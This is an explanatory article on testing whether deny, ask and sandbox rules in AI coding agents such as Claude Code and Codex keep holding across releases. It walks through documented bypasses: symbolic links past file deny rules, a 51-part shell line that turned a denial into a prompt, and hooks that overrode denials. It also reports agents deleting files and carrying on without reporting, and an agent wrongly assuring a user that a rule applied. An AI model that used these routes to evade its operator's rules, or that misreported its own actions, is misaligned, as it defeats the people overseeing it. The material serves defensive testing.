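# Verifying that access-control rules in AI coding agents keep holding across software updates

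## What permission rules and sandboxes do, and what it means for a rule to keep holding

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that lets a language model read and edit files, run commands and call tools in a software project. It usually runs on a developer's own machine with that developer's privileges, so a badly formed command can also reach personal documents, passwords and other projects. The companies that make these agents (vendors) offer two kinds of limit to reduce this risk. A permission rule is a line of configuration that allows an action, denies it, or holds it until a person approves. A sandbox is a set of limits on a running process's file and network access, which the operating system or a proxy enforces regardless of the permission rules.

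The operator, who deploys and configures the agent, typically writes these limits once, but the vendor changes the program with almost every release. A regression is a fault in which something that worked in an earlier release stops working in a later one. If an update breaks an allow rule, users soon complain because the agent starts asking for approval it shouldn't need, but a broken deny rule has no visible effect until the agent attempts what the rule forbade.

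### One command, from the model to the operating system

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests and publish the result, and the model proposes `npm test && git push origin main`. The model has no access to the machine, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names the shell tool and contains the command as text. The agent program passes this request to its approval gate, which compares the proposed action with the rules and determines whether to run the command, prompt the developer for approval, or block it.

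The gate checks the text of the command. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the program splits the line at shell operators such as `&&`, strips a fixed list of wrappers that only launch another command, such as `timeout`, and compares each remaining piece with the rules. Here it checks `npm test` and `git push origin main` separately, and both must pass for the line to run without a prompt. If no rule matches, a setting called the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, the developer usually sees a prompt unless the program recognises the command as read-only. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews the action instead. Instructions in a prompt or project file influence what the model attempts but not what the gate allows.

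Once the gate approves a command, the agent program starts a shell to run it, and the gate plays no further part. For example, `npm test` runs whatever is set as the project's test script. That script may start a dozen other programs, none of which appear in the text the gate checked.

The sandbox acts at this point, if the operator has turned it on. Anthropic uses the Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux to confine the shell and every process that descends from it. Network connections have to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against a list. If the test script tries to open a file in a forbidden folder, the operating system blocks it, even though the gate approved the command.

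A shell is only one route to a file. The agent also has built-in tools for reading and editing, which the agent program carries out itself. In Claude Code the permission rules apply to those tools and the sandbox does not. Hooks (the operator's own scripts, which the agent runs at set moments) and local servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, also run outside the sandbox. A deny rule on reading a folder can nevertheless take effect in both places, because, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains, the program merges the paths in permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. For such a rule, with the sandbox on, coverage looks like this:

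| Route to the file | Gate applies the rule | Sandbox applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in read tool | Yes | No |
| Shell command that names the file, such as `cat` | Yes, if the program recognises the command | Yes |
| Script that an approved command starts | No | Yes |
| Hook or local tool server | No | No |

The Claude Code sandbox is off by default, so the right-hand column is empty on a fresh installation. Codex, by contrast, starts on a developer's machine with network access off and write access to little beyond the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, commands that Codex launches, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits.

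### Which rule wins

Several rules can match one action, so the gate needs an order. Claude Code evaluates deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. How specific a rule is plays no role. A small rule set shows the consequences:

```json
"permissions": {
  "deny":  ["Bash(sudo *)", "Read(./secrets/**)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git *)"]
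}
```

`git commit` matches only the broad allow rule and runs. `git push origin main` matches both the allow rule and the ask rule, so the developer gets a prompt. Any line that contains a `sudo` command fails, even if every other command on the line is permitted. Reading a file in `secrets` with `cat` also fails, because the program recognises `cat` and applies the file rule to it.

Codex arrives at the same outcomes by another description. In OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions, `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`, and where several rules match, the most restrictive decision applies. The counterpart of the Git lines above would be:

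```python
prefix_rule(pattern=["git"], decision="allow")
prefix_rule(pattern=["git", "push"], decision="prompt")
```

A push again produces a prompt. `allow` permits more in Codex than in Claude Code, because it lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI labels the feature experimental. A rule's author can attach example commands that Codex checks when it loads the file.

Both products apply the strictest decision among all matching rules, with deny stricter than ask and ask stricter than allow. The order of lines within a rule set therefore should not matter, and a new allow rule should never weaken an existing denial. Claude Code has a documented exception. A deny-list entry that begins with an exclamation mark exempts paths from the entries listed before it, so adding an entry can make the deny list less strict. The exemption applies only to rules from the same settings source, so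 a repository cannot use it to weaken managed settings, which an organisation imposes on its developers' agents and the developers cannot override. OpenAI uses settings of this kind in its own deployment of Codex to require the sandbox, as well as approval for unfamiliar network domains.

Deciding whether a rule matches is much harder to program correctly than taking a maximum, and the two vendors do it differently. Codex splits a shell line into separate commands only when the line consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a redirection, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex treats the whole script as one command and applies the rules to that. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because a permission for `git` can't also allow another command in the same script. But it makes `forbidden` rules less strict, because a rule written for a command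 inside the script no longer matches, and blocking that command is left to the approval policy and the sandbox. Claude Code also looks for denied commands inside subshells and loops, which makes its permission check more complicated.

### What the vendors promise

Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for shell commands covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program run under another path or from inside a script, or an interpreter that does the same job without the program. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture, calls such rules "guardrails against accidents". The instructor lets the agent run every shell command unprompted, except those matching about twenty denied patterns, and relies on committed work and on reading the changes afterwards,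 but warns students in the slides against copying this setup.

Other rules provide stronger guarantees. A deny rule that names an entire tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the model is not told that the tool exists. A deny rule on a file path provides an intermediate guarantee. Anthropic says the program makes a best-effort attempt to apply it to the built-in reading tools and also applies it to shell commands the program recognises, but not to scripts that open files on their own.

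Anthropic recommends the sandbox for any restriction that must hold however a command is worded, but lists several reservations. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files with credentials. Anthropic also argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because a compromised agent can send out the keys it reads if it has no network limit, and can alter the system to regain network access if it has no file limit. If the sandbox cannot start because a package is missing or the platform lacks support, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that an action goes through when the program cannot complete a check. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead, which is called failing closed.

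Codex also allows broad read access by default because compilers and build tools need files from outside the repository, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. Narrower read limits were supposed to be configurable, but Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its own users, warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer whatever the configuration. This may have changed since, but it shows why an operator should treat documentation as what the vendor intends and separately check how the installed version behaves.

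These stated limits matter for assigning blame. If an agent deletes files through a script despite a rule that denies `rm`, the operator has run into a limit that Anthropic documents. The product is at fault when a deny rule fails to block a form of command that the documentation lists as covered.

### Failures without an attacker

Permission rules and sandboxes matter even to users whom nobody is attacking. The best evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. About 70% came from GitHub issue pages, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The paper identified the model as a cause in 168 reports. Prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker steers the model, was involved in just 21. Far more often,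 the model took a wrong action by itself (130 reports), such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, or failed to follow an explicit instruction (56).

In many of these cases, rules and sandboxes were in place but did not help. Zhong and colleagues count 147 reports in which these guardrails failed. In 77 of them, the agent used the shell to do something that a rule would have blocked through a built-in tool, and in 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. The sandbox contributed to the failure in 41, sometimes because it blocked legitimate work so often that the user turned it off.

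Public reports are a skewed sample because people write up disasters but seldom write up a denial that worked, so the study's figures give no failure rate. The figures also can't be used to rank products, since a popular agent attracts more complaints. An agent did the first round of labelling for most of the reports, and the researchers reviewed its output. The study does show that agents in ordinary use attempt the actions that rules exist to stop. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had happened, so an operator cannot rely on the agent to report a problem.

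*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a smaller case, in a training project split across two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material full of fake credentials and deliberately insecure examples. A single dot in a deny rule made it protect the wrong repository. The agent did what Bell Main had meant to forbid, told her so more than once, and apologised.

### What "holds" means

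For testing purposes, a rule holds in a given version, configuration and environment if no action it forbids has the effect the rule is meant to prevent. Formally, let *s* be the complete set-up (agent program, model, operating system, configuration and plugins) and *F(r)* the set of actions that rule *r* forbids. Then *r* holds in *s* if, for every action *a* in *F(r)*, attempting *a* in *s* does not bring about that effect.

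A rule holds if the effect it forbids does not happen. For a rule on a secrets folder, that effect is the folder's contents reaching the model or a process it started. If the gate blocks one command but the model gets the contents with another, the rule has not held. The rule has still held if the gate allows a script that the sandbox then stops from reading the folder.

Before anyone can test a rule, the operator has to decide what belongs in *F(r)*. If the operator takes a deny rule on `rm` to mean "the agent deletes nothing", the rule does not hold in any version of Claude Code without further protection, and Anthropic has never promised that it would. If the operator takes it to mean "the gate blocks `rm` in the forms that the documentation lists", it may well hold. Much confusion about broken rules comes from operators who want the broader protection but write a rule that covers only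 the listed forms.

Two kinds of test can help check whether a rule still holds. A decision test submits a proposed action to the approval gate and records the gate's decision, without running the action. It is fast and safe, and a tester can repeat it thousands of times, but it cannot detect what a permitted script does when it runs. An effect test attempts the action in a disposable environment, then examines files, processes and network activity. Testers usually use a canary, a harmless marked file or address placed so that any access to it shows that a rule failed.

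Effect tests can also mislead, because if the model declines to try the forbidden action, the canary stays untouched whether or not the gate works. In its instructions for checking the sandbox, Anthropic warns that a command the developer types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so the developer has to run the check through the agent.

Neither sort of test can establish the "for every" in the definition, because the same shell command can be written in an unlimited number of ways. If five features, such as the path to the program and the quoting, can vary independently and each has ten variants, a single action already has 100,000 forms.

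Random testing gives only limited assurance that a rule holds. If a rule fails on 1% of forbidden attempts, the chance that it blocks all of 300 random attempts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 clean results justify some confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tester sampled attempts in the proportions in which they occur in real use. This estimate may not apply to an attacker, or to a model that has just been blocked and is looking for another way to finish its task, because neither chooses attempts at random.

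Testers also struggle to know the right answer for thousands of unusual commands. Differential testing avoids part of this problem by giving the same input to two systems, or two versions of one system, and examining every disagreement. It cannot detect a mistake that both share.

### Why a pass expires

Every test result belongs to one set-up *s*. Change any component and the result describes a set-up that no longer exists.

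The agent program changes most often. Claude Code did not check the files that the `tee` command writes until version 2.1.269. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable the option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, even if the developer's own settings had disabled it. Codex version 0.115 moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap and dropped support for version 1 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

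A new model can reduce a rule's coverage even if the gate doesn't change. If a command rule covers the form that the model usually writes, its coverage depends on whether the new model keeps writing commands in that form. In Claude Code, for example, an operator can deny calls that request a particular model for a subordinate agent, and the gate compares the rule with the literal value in the call. A rule for `opus` matches that short name, but it doesn't match the full identifier for the same model or a call that omits the value.

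A change to the operating system can stop rules from holding even when the agent itself is not updated. For example, if someone rebuilds a machine image without bubblewrap, which the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the operator has configured it to exit instead, and every rule that depended on the sandbox stops holding.

The same rule can mean different things depending on which settings file it is in. In a project's settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` refers to a folder in that project. In the user's personal settings, it refers to a folder under `~/.claude`, so it doesn't protect the project's secrets. Plugins can also change what a rule does. On machines with neither managed settings nor a company login, a type of Claude Code plugin called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

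### Two older standards

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included fail-safe defaults among their design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless something explicitly grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause refusals, which users report, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to let people in and may go unnoticed in normal use.

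A list of allowed network domains that starts out empty meets this standard. A list of denied commands does not, because the default applies to any command its author forgot. The standard also covers checks that fail partway through. Codex offers an optional reviewer, a second agent that rules on approval requests, and if its review crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the action does not run.

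In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a mechanism for controlling access in a system, which became known as the reference monitor. He required that the system invoke it on every access, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Approval gates cannot meet the first requirement because they check only tool calls and don't control what a process does once it is running. The Claude Code sandbox covers those processes but not the built-in file tools. Both vendors guard against tampering, since an agent that could rewrite its own settings could grant itself any permission. The Claude Code sandbox blocks writes to the settings files, and Codex keeps its configuration folder read-only inside the workspace.

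Size is the requirement that matters most for updates. Zhong and colleagues measured the default command filters of several agents. Codex had 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code, and GitHub's Copilot in VS Code had 122 rules in 5,600. Claude Code had roughly 150 rules, in code that is not public. A few thousand lines is small for software, but these lines have to predict how a shell will interpret text, and the gate's developers do not control the shell or the programs it starts. A sandbox does not need to make this prediction because it acts on the file access itself. However, it relies on an operating-system kernel for enforcement, and no operator can analyse a kernel completely either.

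## File deny rules in Claude Code: repaired in 2025 and again in 2026

In October 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic published two advisories with nearly identical descriptions of file deny rules that Claude Code had failed to apply. In both cases, the agent could reach a forbidden file through a symbolic link. These failures occurred even though a deny rule on a file looks easier to enforce than one on a command, because the approval gate only has to compare a path with a pattern, not predict how a shell will interpret a line of text.

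### One file, several names

A symbolic link is an entry in the file system that holds the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. Developers use links to share one configuration file among several projects, for example. Git stores links too, so a developer who clones a repository can end up with links that a stranger chose.

Suppose an operator denies `Read(./secrets/**)`, and the project's `docs` folder contains a link to a file in `secrets`. If the agent tries to read the link and the gate compares only the requested path with the rule, the gate allows the read because the rule doesn't cover `docs`. The operating system then follows the link and returns the secret file.

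To prevent this, the program has to resolve the path, which means replacing every link in it with its target, before it applies the rules. Deny and allow rules need opposite treatment. If *p* is the requested path and *t* is the same path after resolution:

- a deny rule should apply if either *p* or *t* matches it;
- an allow rule should apply only if both *p* and *t* match it.

Programmers can easily make mistakes when resolving links. A new file doesn't exist yet, so the program must resolve the folder that will contain it. The path in a rule may also include a link. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule for `/tmp` won't match a resolved path unless the program resolves the rule too. Someone can also change a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. Every tool that touches files must handle links correctly, either in its own code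 or through shared code.

### The two advisories

The first flaw is CVE-2025-59829 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), Claude Code did not account for links when it checked deny rules, so it could access a denied file through a link it had access to. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes the second flaw as a failure to "strictly enforce" deny rules when Claude Code reached a file through a link.

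| | CVE-2025-59829 | CVE-2026-25724 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 October 2025 | 6 February 2026 |
| Affected versions | All before 1.0.120 | All before 2.1.7 |
| Repaired in | 1.0.120 | 2.1.7 |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 2.3 (low) | 2.3 (low) |
| HackerOne user credited | vinai | ofirh |

CVSS is the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. The low scores come from the GitHub advisories, which OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) and GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reproduce. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the second flaw as a serious loss of confidentiality requiring no user involvement, while the GitHub advisory scored it as a minor loss requiring some. A company that rushes patches only for scores above 7 would therefore fix this flaw immediately or later, depending on which score its scanner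 uses. Neither score reflects what the operator keeps in the denied file.

In both cases Anthropic credited an outside researcher who had an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws to companies. The second researcher's employer, Terra Security, described the discovery in *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*. The researcher had noticed that several security-testing tools were wrappers around Claude Code and wondered what would happen if someone ran one on a malicious repository. After reading Anthropic's documentation on excluding sensitive files, the researcher tested that one feature and found that a link bypassed it.

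Anthropic released version 2.1.7, which contained the repair, before version 2.1.20 came out on 27 January 2026. Users with automatic updates therefore had the repair at least ten days before the advisory. Organisations that delay updates to test them first did not have it that early, and they had little reason to hurry until the advisory appeared.

### Regression, incomplete repair or untested path

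Three explanations could account for the second advisory. The first is a regression: version 1.0.120 may have blocked the link correctly before a later release broke the check. The second is an incomplete repair. Version 1.0.120 may have handled some links and missed others, for example by blocking a link to a file but not a link to the folder above it. The third is an untested path through the program. Anthropic may have repaired the check in one tool while another tool with its own check kept the original fault.

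The published evidence does not show which of these happened. The second advisory covers every version before 2.1.7, including 1.0.120 and its successors, which the first advisory had declared repaired. This does not rule out a regression, even though the range literally implies that the fault was present all along, because such ranges usually mean only that nobody has identified the release that introduced the fault. OSV marks that release as unknown for the first flaw and counts every version before the repair as affected by default. The record of the second flaw also gives only an upper limit, and neither the second advisory nor Terra Security mentions the first flaw.

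Outsiders can't compare the code either. For its analysis *CVE-2025-59829*, the security company Miggo looked for the first repair in Anthropic's public repository and found neither the change nor a tag for any 1.x version.

After the two deny-rule repairs, link handling was still wrong in at least two other places. In version 2.1.69, released in March 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that let the agent create files outside the working directory through a linked folder when it was in the mode that accepts edits automatically. In version 2.1.89, released in April, it made allow rules for absolute paths check a link's target as well as the requested path. These faults suggest that the tools and modes did not share one resolved path. An untested path is therefore the most likely explanation for the February advisory, though this is an inference from related faults.

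Running the 2026 case on version 1.0.120 would show whether the fault was a regression. If the gate blocks it there, a later release broke the rule, and repeating the test on later versions would identify which one. If 1.0.120 fails too, varying the type of link and the tool separately would distinguish an incomplete repair from an untested path.

The distinction affects which test would have prevented the second advisory. If the flaw was a regression, rerunning the 2025 test would have been enough. If the first repair was incomplete, the test would have needed to cover more kinds of file path. If the flaw was in an untested code path, the test would have needed to try the same file paths through more tools.

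### Other rules that failed, according to the changelog

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which contains release notes for each version of Claude Code, lists eleven repairs to deny or ask rules from 2.1.21 (28 January 2026) to 2.1.114 (18 April). Each repair fixed a named rule, or a class of rules, that had let something through or applied too weakly.

| What went wrong | Repairs | Versions |
|---|---|---|
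| The gate missed or weakened the rule for some forms of a command | 5 | 2.1.72, 2.1.90, 2.1.98 (two), 2.1.113 |
| A hook or another setting overrode the rule | 5 | 2.1.34, 2.1.74, 2.1.77, 2.1.101, 2.1.110 |
| The model could still see and attempt a denied server's tools | 1 | 2.1.78 |

The count is a minimum, because it leaves out faults that affected only allow rules or the sandbox, as well as vague entries such as one about "bash security parsing edge cases". It is also a poor measure of quality, because a vendor that looks for faults and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither.

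Three of the overrides involved hooks, which are the operator's own scripts, and Anthropic repaired all three within a month. Until version 2.1.77, a hook that returned "allow" could bypass a deny rule, even one in managed settings. Anthropic fixed this on 17 March. On 10 April it fixed a fault that let a hook turn a denial into a prompt by returning "ask". On 15 April it fixed another, in which a hook could change the proposed action and Claude Code didn't check the new version against the deny rules. If all three faults already existed in March, testing every possible hook response against one deny rule would have exposed them together.

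Anthropic labels none of the eleven permission faults as a regression, though it uses that label for other faults and often names the release that introduced them. For example, release 2.1.105 stopped users from pasting a login code, and 2.1.108 fixed this. For each permission fault, either the rule had never worked in that case or Anthropic did not publish when it stopped working. The changelog therefore confirms that the rules failed, but not that any of them had worked before in those cases.

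The clearest confirmed loss concerns the sandbox. In version 2.1.92, Anthropic shipped a small helper program with both Linux editions, "restoring" a block on unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine exchange data. A file had been missing from the package, so the rule and the gate's logic could have been correct throughout. An effect test can detect this kind of loss if it runs on the package that users install, but a decision test can't.

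Some faults that disabled rules were outside the matching code. If a rule had the same name as a built-in JavaScript property, Claude Code silently ignored the entire settings file, including every deny rule in it. Anthropic lists the fix under both 2.1.97 and 2.1.98, on consecutive days, and doesn't explain whether the first attempt failed. Since 2.1.94, its VS Code extension has shown a warning when a settings file can't be read, so that users know their rules are not in force.

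Similar repairs continued later in the year, including one to file rules in version 2.1.260. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026), a summary on a Japanese company's developer blog, Claude Code had discarded file rules as invalid if the path contained parentheses, and the sandbox for shell commands ignored them as well, so folders that should have been read-only were writable. Because Claude Code copies the paths in permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, one mistake in reading a rule disabled both layers. The sandbox can back up the file rules only if a mistake in reading them does not also affect its own settings.

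The same release also fixed an opposite fault that users would have noticed immediately, because a single malformed pattern made every file edit fail.

An update can also change what a correct rule means. Classmethod (2026) reports that version 2.1.214 changed the scope of allow rules such as `Edit(src/**)`, so developers with several projects in one repository might see more prompts until they rewrote the rule. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in version 2.1.246 Anthropic fixed a fault in which the sandbox's file configuration did not follow the command-line option that selects which settings to load.

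In November 2026 Anthropic listed two of the repairs as changes rather than fixes, so anyone who reads only the bug fixes would miss them. One extended the checks on `cp` and `mv` to commands that spell out the program's path. The other addressed a case where an ask rule set for one session and one exact command could turn a broader denial into a prompt.

An unofficial field guide by theorydelta, which collects user complaints about deny rules, refers to three regressions. That count is much weaker evidence than a vendor's advisory, because a user who reports a broken rule may have misspelled it, saved it in the wrong settings file, or expected protection that Anthropic never promised. The guide's recommendation to try a known denied pattern after each upgrade is still sound.

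### GhostApproval: the same flaw in six tools

Other coding agents have mishandled links too. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, found that six coding agents could follow a link and write to a file outside the project. A malicious repository could use this to take over the developer's machine. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* found no evidence that attackers had done so.

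Wiz's test differed slightly from the cases in the two advisories, where a deny rule should have blocked the action outright. In Wiz's test, three of the tools asked the user for approval before writing, but the prompt showed the link instead of the file that would change. The other three wrote to the file without waiting for approval.

| Tool | How approval failed | Repair, as of 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
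| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered to undo | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May |
| Cursor | Asked about the link's name | Version 3.0, 5 June |
| Google Antigravity | Asked about the link's name | 22 May (Wiz lists version 1.19.6) |
| Augment | Did not ask | None |
| Windsurf | Wrote before the user could answer | None |
| Claude Code | Asked about the link's name | Report rejected; 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn |

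Amazon's flaw is CVE-2026-12958 and Cursor's is CVE-2026-50549. The three vendors that fixed their tools did so twelve to fourteen weeks after Wiz's report. During that time, an operator could have learned of the problem only by running its own test. Once Amazon released its fix, customers received it automatically only if their networks allowed the update.

Anthropic closed the report one day after Wiz submitted it, calling the scenario "outside our current threat model". It pointed out that the user had confirmed trust in the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. This position makes the user responsible for what a trusted repository contains. It has some merit, because a person who trusts a malicious repository and lets an agent run its test scripts has already let the attacker's code run, and a more accurate prompt would block only one route of attack.

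Wiz replied that people can consent only to what they know about. In its test, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file as a link to Claude's settings file, but the prompt showed the user only a request to edit a project file.

The user's trust in the directory does little to support Anthropic's argument, because Terra Security's scenario also began with a malicious repository that the user had opened, and Anthropic treated that one as a vulnerability and repaired it. Anthropic's argument then depends on the user's approval, and on that point Wiz has the better case. An ask rule is meant to let a person decide whether a particular effect should happen. If the prompt names one file and the program changes another, nobody has decided about the second. The rule therefore failed the standard that a rule holds only if it prevents the effect it was meant to prevent.

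Wiz's argument from how other vendors responded is less persuasive. It writes that most of the vendors treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, but its own table shows that three of six did, while two others had only acknowledged the report. Wiz also sells a product that detects this attack, and SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Wiz belongs to Google, one of the three vendors Wiz praises. Neither fact casts doubt on the technical finding, which Amazon and Cursor confirmed by issuing fixes.

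Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about dates. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that the link warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42, released on 13 February, as affected, and the release notes for 2.1.32 do not mention a warning. Perhaps the warning existed but did not appear in the situation Wiz tested. A saved copy of the prompt from each version would have settled the question quickly.

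### A permanent test for one denied file

All of these cases call for much the same test. The tester creates one canary file containing a random string, denies access to it, and then tries to reach it by every kind of path and through every tool that can read or write files. Past repairs supply the list of paths:

| Path to the canary | Repair that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| Plain path, relative and absolute | None; this is the baseline |
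| Link to the file | 1.0.120 and 2.1.7 |
| New file in a linked folder | 2.1.69 |
| Folder whose name contains parentheses | 2.1.260 |
| Drive letter in the other case, on Windows | 2.1.111 |
| System folder that is itself a link, on macOS | 2.1.113 |

The test should cover eight tools: the built-in ones for reading, editing, writing and searching, a shell command called by name and again by full path, an approved script, and a subagent. Trying each tool on five kinds of path takes 40 attempts on one machine, or 80 if the tester runs every attempt both with and without the sandbox.

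Some attempts should succeed, because Anthropic does not promise to stop a script from opening the file when the sandbox is off. The tester therefore records the documented result for each combination and compares the actual result with it. If a read should be blocked, the random string must not appear in anything the model receives. If a write should be blocked, the file must be unchanged. For ask rules, the tester also saves the prompt, checks that it names the real target, and confirms that nothing changes on disk before the prompt is answered. This last check would have caught the fault in Amazon Q and Windsurf.

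The tester also needs proof that the model made each attempt. The debug log helps, because Claude Code has recorded denials there since version 2.1.27. The tester can check whether each tool works by running the same attempts on a second file that the rules permit.

This is a small part of a full re-verification suite, but it has to run on every release before developers receive that release, and the tester should keep each case even after the vendor repairs the fault. If someone had kept the October 2025 case and run it on each version up to 2.1.7, the results would show whether that protection had ever lapsed.

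## A limit on checking that turned a denial into a question

In the symbolic-link cases, Claude Code's approval gate compared the wrong path with the deny rules. In a fault that became public in April 2026, the gate skipped the comparison if a shell line joined more than 50 commands, and asked the user whether to run the whole line.

### Fifty parts

The security company Adversa AI found the fault by reading Claude Code's recently leaked source code. According to its report *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, an internal Anthropic ticket recorded that the interface froze on long compound commands because the program analysed every part separately. Anthropic's engineers therefore capped the analysis at 50 parts. A comment in the code described the prompt as a "safe default", since the program could not prove that a longer line was safe, and noted that legitimate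 commands don't split into that many parts.

That is roughly true of commands people type. But a model can write a line of any length, and text planted in a malicious repository can get it to write a long one that looks like an ordinary build.

Adversa then tested this with a deny rule on one command. Claude Code refused the command when it was run alone. When the command was part of a line with 51 parts, Claude Code instead asked the user for approval, with a note that there were "too many to safety-check individually", and a user who agreed would have run the denied command.

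Adversa emphasizes the agent's reply in the first test, which assured the user that the rule applied regardless of what else was on the line. But the model probably wrote that reply, and the model doesn't enforce the rules. Anthropic's current documentation is a better standard for judging the product. It states that a deny rule applies when any part of a compound command matches, and it lists no exception for lines with many parts.

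### Why the fallback suited allow rules only

The strictest decision wins, so a line whose parts would separately receive decisions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ should receive max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ). Above the cap, the gate always returned "ask".

| Strictest decision among the parts | Decision above the cap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Ask | Stricter than the rules |
| Ask | Ask | None |
| Deny | Ask | Weaker than the rules |

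The comment in the code is correct for the first row, where the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. In the last row, the same fallback fails open, because the action can go ahead if someone approves it. The prompt also moved the decision to the developer, who could waive the deny rule without knowing it existed, even if the rule came from managed settings.

Adversa is only half right to call the bypass silent, because the prompt in its own test showed that the check was missing. But the prompt did not name the rule that would have blocked the line, and a developer looking at 51 build steps has little reason to search them for one forbidden command.

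Adversa's headline explanation is weaker still. Adversa says Anthropic skipped the checks because they used too many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), but the ticket it cites is about a frozen interface. Comparing commands with deny rules is ordinary string matching, which needs no model, and Adversa itself calls it cheap. The prompt gave the number of parts, so the program had already split the line and only had to compare the parts with the rules.

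Adversa proposed three repairs. Anthropic could refuse every line above the cap, which takes a one-line change and lets the agent retry with shorter lines that the gate can check. It could add an early deny check to the existing parser, the code that splits a line into commands. Or it could compare all the parts with the deny rules first and cap only the slower analysis. Adversa prefers this third option, which keeps the interface fast and returns "ask" only when no deny rule matches.

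A newer parser in the same source code reportedly already checked deny rules before falling back to a prompt, but Anthropic had not enabled it in public builds. If Adversa read the code correctly, differential testing of the two parsers on long lines could have exposed the fault, but tests of the newer parser alone would have passed even though customers' copies were faulty.

### Builds with nobody to ask

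Many companies run coding agents in automated builds, where no person is present to answer a prompt. Adversa claims that in these builds the "ask" fallback approves the command automatically. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, quotes Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, who also saw the main risk in such builds. Adversa's published test used an interactive session, so it doesn't support the claim about automatic approval in builds.

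A small experiment from July suggests otherwise. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, ran Claude Code non-interactively with a single rule allowing edits in the top-level `src` folder. He asked it to create one file in that folder and another in a nested folder also named `src`. Only the first file appeared, so the missing approval did not count as permission. The experiment tested file writing in a version released three months after Adversa's report, so it can't settle what a 51-part shell command did in April.

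The effect of an "ask" depends on how the operator has configured the build. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as containers. An operator can also connect a program that answers permission requests, and one that approves every request turns every "ask" into an "allow". In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code instead denies any call it would otherwise have asked about. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting with a similar effect for terminal sessions, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, which denies the call and lets the agent continue working.

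Until version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, compound shell commands could run without the prompts required by ask rules or safety checks if the agent was in auto mode or `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic did not specify in its release note whether this included the prompt for lines above the cap.

### Which version contained the repair

On 4 April Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the fault in version 2.1.90, under the name "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". Cyber Security News' *Critical Claude Code Flaw Silently Bypasses Developer-Configured Security Rules* repeats this. Claw Times, a much weaker source, dates the fix to 6 April, but Anthropic's changelog lists no release that day. Salmon's article of 9 April still quotes Rahimov as saying Anthropic had the fix internally but had not shipped it.

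The changelog only partly supports Adversa's version. The phrase appears in the notes for 2.1.90, but in a list of improvements to the PowerShell tool. Adversa located the fault in the file that handles permissions for Bash, a separate tool. Anthropic also dates that release 1 April, the day before Adversa published. No entry from 2.1.84 to 2.1.114 mentions a 50-part limit. The closest entry for Bash, in 2.1.98, is a fix for deny rules that turned into prompts for certain piped commands.

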